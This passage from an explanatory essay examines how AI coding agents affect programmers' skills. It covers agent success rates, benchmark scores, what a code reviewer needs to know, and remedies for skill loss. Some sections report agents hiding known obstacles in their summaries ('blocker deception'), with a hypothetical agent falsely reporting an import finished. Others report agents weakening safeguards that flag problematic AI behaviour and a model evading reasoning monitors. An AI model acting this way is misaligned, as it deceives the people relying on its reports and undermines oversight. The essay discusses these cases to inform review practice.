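
16 / d²

people in each group. For a difference as large as the one in the Trio trial, that is about 29. But skill may fade slowly, and to detect a loss of 0.2 standard deviations they would need about 400. If they also tested everyone at the start, and the first scores predicted the later ones well (a correlation of 0.8), they could manage with about 140.

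They would also have to persuade one group to work without AI for months. Shen and Tamkin had trouble getting people to do this for even an hour. In their first two pilots, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

It is also too late to test most developers before they start using AI. Some firms may still have their programmers' scores from coding tests taken when they applied, and could give them a similar test now. Most would probably do worse whether or not they used AI, since they no longer practice for such tests. It would therefore be more useful to compare programmers who have since delegated most of their coding to AI with colleagues who had similar original scores but have not.

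## Does lost skill matter when AI writes the code, and what preserves it?

Coding agents now do much of what programmers used to do by hand, but programmers still need some of their old skills, mainly those for finding and judging mistakes. At the end of 2026, agents still need help with many longer tasks, and some of their mistakes get past the tests. Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it again. Researchers have tested a few ways of preserving the skills that programmers still need, mostly on students.

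### How often agents need help

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated how often agents finished its researchers' tasks without any human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work affected agents' success more than its length did. Between August and mid-October, agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models.

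The rise since March may not be entirely due to better agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures overstate the agents' progress if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, but understate it if they now trust agents with harder work.

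The other 54% of the shorter tasks were not all failures either, because an agent may succeed with help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI report, covering January to July, in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. An intervention could be a one-line clarification or a long search for a bug, and only the second requires much programming skill.

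Agents may soon need much less help. The share of shorter tasks they completed alone rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, or from odds of 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds kept growing at that rate, agents would complete about 71% of these tasks alone by May 2027 and 87% by December 2027. This is a rough projection from two estimates, but it would be unwise to assume that agents won't improve.

Even so, programmers may not get fewer problems to solve. Suppose Ines gives her agent 20 such tasks a week and it needs help with 54% of them, or about 11. If a better agent needs help with only 13%, but she gives it 100 tasks a week, she has to help with 13. Those 13 will probably be harder, since the agent can do the easier ones.

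### Working code that maintainers would reject

Programmers expect more from a code change than passing tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's code. The maintainers' criteria include the quality of the tests and whether the change stays within scope.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the harder version, uses tasks that more than 20 open-source developers built from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at its launch in October, 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison by Anthropic, which makes both models.

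This does not mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the changes. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, and the others get a partial or full score. Roughly,

average score = share that pass every blocking criterion × average score of those that pass

If the solutions that passed scored 80% on average, about 61% of them passed.

The instructions in FrontierCode are deliberately incomplete. Cognition contrasts them with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which asks for a faster copy of part of a Python library. The instructions for that task list what the agent can leave out, mention that Python treats 1 and True as equal, and set a target of 5,000 times the original speed. Models have become very good at tasks like this. A FrontierCode task may instead report a bug in one place and leave the agent to find the same bug in similar code elsewhere.

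Weaker models did much worse on the new version than on the previous one, FrontierCode 1.1:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The new tasks require larger changes, and Cognition also added 43% more blocking criteria. Adding criteria lowers a weaker model's success rate by a larger proportion. If an agent meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets a change with 10 requirements completely right 60% of the time and one with 14 requirements 49% of the time. For an agent that meets each requirement 90% of the time, the success rate falls from 35% to 23%.

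So an agent can do nearly everything right and still fail half of its large changes. Ines then has to find the one requirement in 14 that it missed, and she will have more to find if her firm chooses a cheaper model. Most of her changes will be easier than the FrontierCode tasks, though, because maintainers designed those to be difficult. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how agents do on routine work.

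Some problems appear only after many changes. In tests described in *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended the same code, and its structure deteriorated and it became wordier. For example, an agent might write the rule for retrying a payment in five places over a year. Each change looks fine to a reviewer who sees it alone, but the next programmer who changes the rule may find only four of the copies. The agents in these tests date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

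### Obstacles that agents don't mention

A reviewer often starts with the agent's summary of its work, which may be incomplete. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

Suppose Ines asks an agent to import this month's customers, but the accounts system rejects the agent's password. The agent finds last month's file, imports it instead and reports that the import is finished. The code is correct and the tests pass. Ines will notice the mistake only if she knows roughly how many customers the firm gained this month, or if she reads the log.

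According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the omissions increased in two tests, where the obstacle could be something like a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced them. So the problem may be fairly easy to fix, but for now a programmer can't rely on an agent's summary instead of checking its work.

### The skills a reviewer needs

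Suppose an agent has changed how Ines's firm retries failed payments. To review the change well, she needs four abilities:

- **Reading code.** She has to see that the program also retries when the bank's reply gets lost, which could charge a customer twice.
- **Diagnosing faults.** If customers do get charged twice, she has to work out whether the cause is the retry, the bank or something else.
- **Judging design.** The agent put the retry rule in the website's code, so the phone app will follow a different rule. She has to recognise that this will cause trouble later.
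- **Knowing what the firm wanted.** She has to know that bank transfers look like failures for two days, so the program should not retry them at all.

In the Trio trial, Shen and Tamkin found that AI assistance impaired the first two of these. The trial did not test design or knowledge of a firm's needs. A programmer may lose her knowledge of those needs even if she keeps her technical skills, because she learns about them largely from colleagues like Tomas.

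The list doesn't include typing code quickly or remembering function names. People who think skills are merely changing have a good case on this point.

### Can tests and AI reviewers replace her?

If AI can also review code, Ines may not need these abilities for long. AI reviewers find faults that people miss. To prepare its benchmark, Cognition started with changes that real projects had already accepted. People and AI checked these changes more closely and often found subtle errors, and in 80% of the tasks the final reference solution differs from the original change. In one case an agent found a security hole in the accepted code, and people confirmed it and reported it to the maintainers.

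Human review is therefore far from perfect, even in well-run projects. But Cognition used people and AI together, and its developers spent far longer on each task than an ordinary reviewer can.

Automated tests also need checking. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, were broken. The estimate is based on checks by human-supervised agents and a separate review by human annotators. A firm's own tests serve a simpler purpose, since they don't have to grade solutions from many different models. Still, if a benchmark that leading AI companies relied on had so many broken tasks, Ines should not assume that the tests her agent wrote are sound.

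AI reviewers are probably weakest where the information they need is not in the code. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious mistakes in a year. Seventy are coding slips and 30 are misunderstandings of what the firm wanted. An AI reviewer catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misunderstandings, so 7 slips and 27 misunderstandings remain. The firm could then add a second reviewer:

| Second reviewer | Serious mistakes left |
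|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Another AI reviewer, just as good and fully independent | 25 |
| Ines, if she looks only for misunderstandings and catches 80% | 12 |
| Ines, if she catches only 30% of them | 26 |

The table shows that a person can add a lot even when the AI is much better at spotting slips, but that she may add no more than a second AI reviewer would once her understanding of the code or the business has faded. Its numbers are invented, so they don't measure how much people contribute in practice. The firm can also reduce the misunderstandings by writing down what it wants, which would help both the agent and the AI reviewer.

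AI reviewers also have to be independent of the agent they check. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These cases concern dangerous behaviour more than ordinary bugs, but a firm would be sensible not to let an agent edit the tests or review rules used to judge its own work.

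Oertel, Klünder and Hebig found that people tend to spot fewer errors in AI-written code than in their own. Someone who approves thirty changes a day will also review each one less carefully. It probably makes sense to leave routine changes to tests and AI reviewers, and to have Ines review only the changes that move money or expose customers' data.

A firm could test whether low-risk changes still need human review by randomly sending some through AI review alone and others through AI and human review. After six months, it could count the faults that reached customers from each group. If the counts were similar, people could safely stop reviewing that kind of change.

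### Which skills are worth keeping

Whether a skill is worth keeping depends on how often people will need it, how much a failure costs and how long it takes to learn again. For skills that people rarely need, a simple formula combines the three:

yearly loss without the skill = n × r × k

Here *n* is the number of times a year that somebody needs the skill and AI can't supply it, *r* is the number of hours it takes to relearn, and *k* is the cost of each hour's delay. The firm should keep the skill if practice costs less than this loss. Some invented examples, with practice at $80 an hour:

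| Skill | n | r | k | Yearly loss | Yearly practice for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a double charge through the payment system | 1 | 40 | $500 | $20,000 | $1,920 (24 hours) |
| Writing complicated text-search patterns by hand | 4 | 1 | $100 | $400 | $480 (6 hours) |
| Writing machine instructions | 0.05 | 300 | $100 | $1,500 | $4,000 (50 hours) |

Ines's firm should pay for practice in tracing payment faults and let the other two skills lapse. If it ever needs machine instructions, it can hire a specialist.

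The formula does not apply to skills people use every week without AI, because the work itself is practice. The skills most at risk are those people rarely use but badly need when something goes wrong. Bainbridge made much the same point about plant operators.

Not everyone on the team has to practise. If only Ines and Tomas keep up the skill, the practice costs $3,840 a year, and one can cover when the other is on holiday. If all ten engineers do, it costs $19,200 a year, almost as much as the loss it prevents.

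The firm can also make failures cheaper. If it can switch back to yesterday's version of the payment program and refund customers automatically, an hour's delay might cost $20 instead of $500. The yearly loss then falls to $800, less than one person's practice costs. For many programs, a reliable way to undo changes may be a better investment than training. Undoing a change does not help when customer data leaks, because nobody can undo a leak.

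However, a skill that isn't worth keeping for its own sake may still help someone learn one that is. Leila may never write a payment program by hand at work, but she may have to write several before she can review one. Nobody knows how many, or whether reading and repairing an agent's code would teach her just as well. The formula therefore suits decisions about experienced programmers better than those about newcomers. It also depends on *n*, which will fall as agents improve, so a firm should redo the calculation every year or so.

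### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Asking for explanations before code | Better scores in the Trio trial, but participants chose how to use AI |
| Tutors that withhold answers | Randomised trials with learners, several of them positive |
| Regular practice without AI | Among pilots, recent practice goes with better flying; for programmers it is only a proposal |
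| Official advice to fly by hand | Based on flight data and expert judgement, not on a trial of the advice |
| Protected training for juniors | Only a proposal |

The advice to ask for an explanation before asking for code is easy to follow, but the Trio trial can't show that it works. To test it properly, researchers would have to require some developers to ask for an explanation first and let others ask for the code right away.

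The habit is also easy to drop on a busy day. A firm could set its assistant to explain the cause of a bug before offering a fix, so that programmers don't have to remember to ask. Ines might learn more if she wrote down her own guess before reading the explanation, because she would find out when she was wrong.

**Tutors that withhold answers** have the strongest evidence behind them, because researchers randomly assigned people to use them. The one in the Turkish school trial prevented nearly all of the loss but brought no gain. ChatGPT's study mode is a commercial version of this idea. Such a tutor suits the hours when Leila is supposed to be learning, but not an emergency at two in the morning, when customers are being charged twice and Ines needs the answer.

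A team could practise regularly by planting a fault in a copy of its payment system once a month and asking a programmer to find it. She would work alone in some drills and, in others, with an agent that confidently identifies the wrong part of the program as the cause, which is the situation she is more likely to face. The faults should vary, because Casner's pilots handled unfamiliar instrument failures badly even when they had practised some standard ones. A yearly drill may be too rare, since the people in the 1971 experiment lost thinking skills after four months without flying.

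Some large technology companies already break their own systems on purpose to see whether they recover. These exercises could include practice without AI, but they mainly test systems and emergency plans, not individual programmers' skill.

Researchers could test fairly easily whether drills work by randomly assigning half of a group of programmers to monthly drills and asking everyone to trace an unfamiliar fault after six months. They would need about 64 people in each half to detect a moderate benefit of 0.5 standard deviations, by the rule of 16/d². Both halves could keep using AI in their daily work, so the study would avoid METR's problem of developers refusing to work without it.

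In 2013, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual-flying errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, for example when the workload is low. The alert's effect is hard to measure because it was a recommendation and airlines were not randomly assigned to follow it.

Its advice about timing would suit programmers well. They should practise on quiet days with work they can easily undo, and use every tool they have in an emergency. But flying by hand mostly trains steering, the skill Casner's pilots had kept best. The programmer's equivalent is writing code by hand, so "no-AI Fridays" spent typing out routine functions might preserve the wrong skill. Tracing a fault or predicting what a change will do would be better practice.

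**Training for juniors.** Anthropic advises managers who introduce AI tools to plan how their engineers will keep learning. A manager could give Leila one afternoon a week without an agent. If the agent makes her twice as fast, her output falls by half for a tenth of the week, or 5% overall, which is a modest loss for a firm that expects to keep her.

She could also explain each important change to Tomas before it goes live, without reading from the agent's summary. He would soon hear whether she understood the code, and he could tell her about the bank transfers. This would take some of their time, and firms that adopted AI to save that time may be reluctant to spend it.
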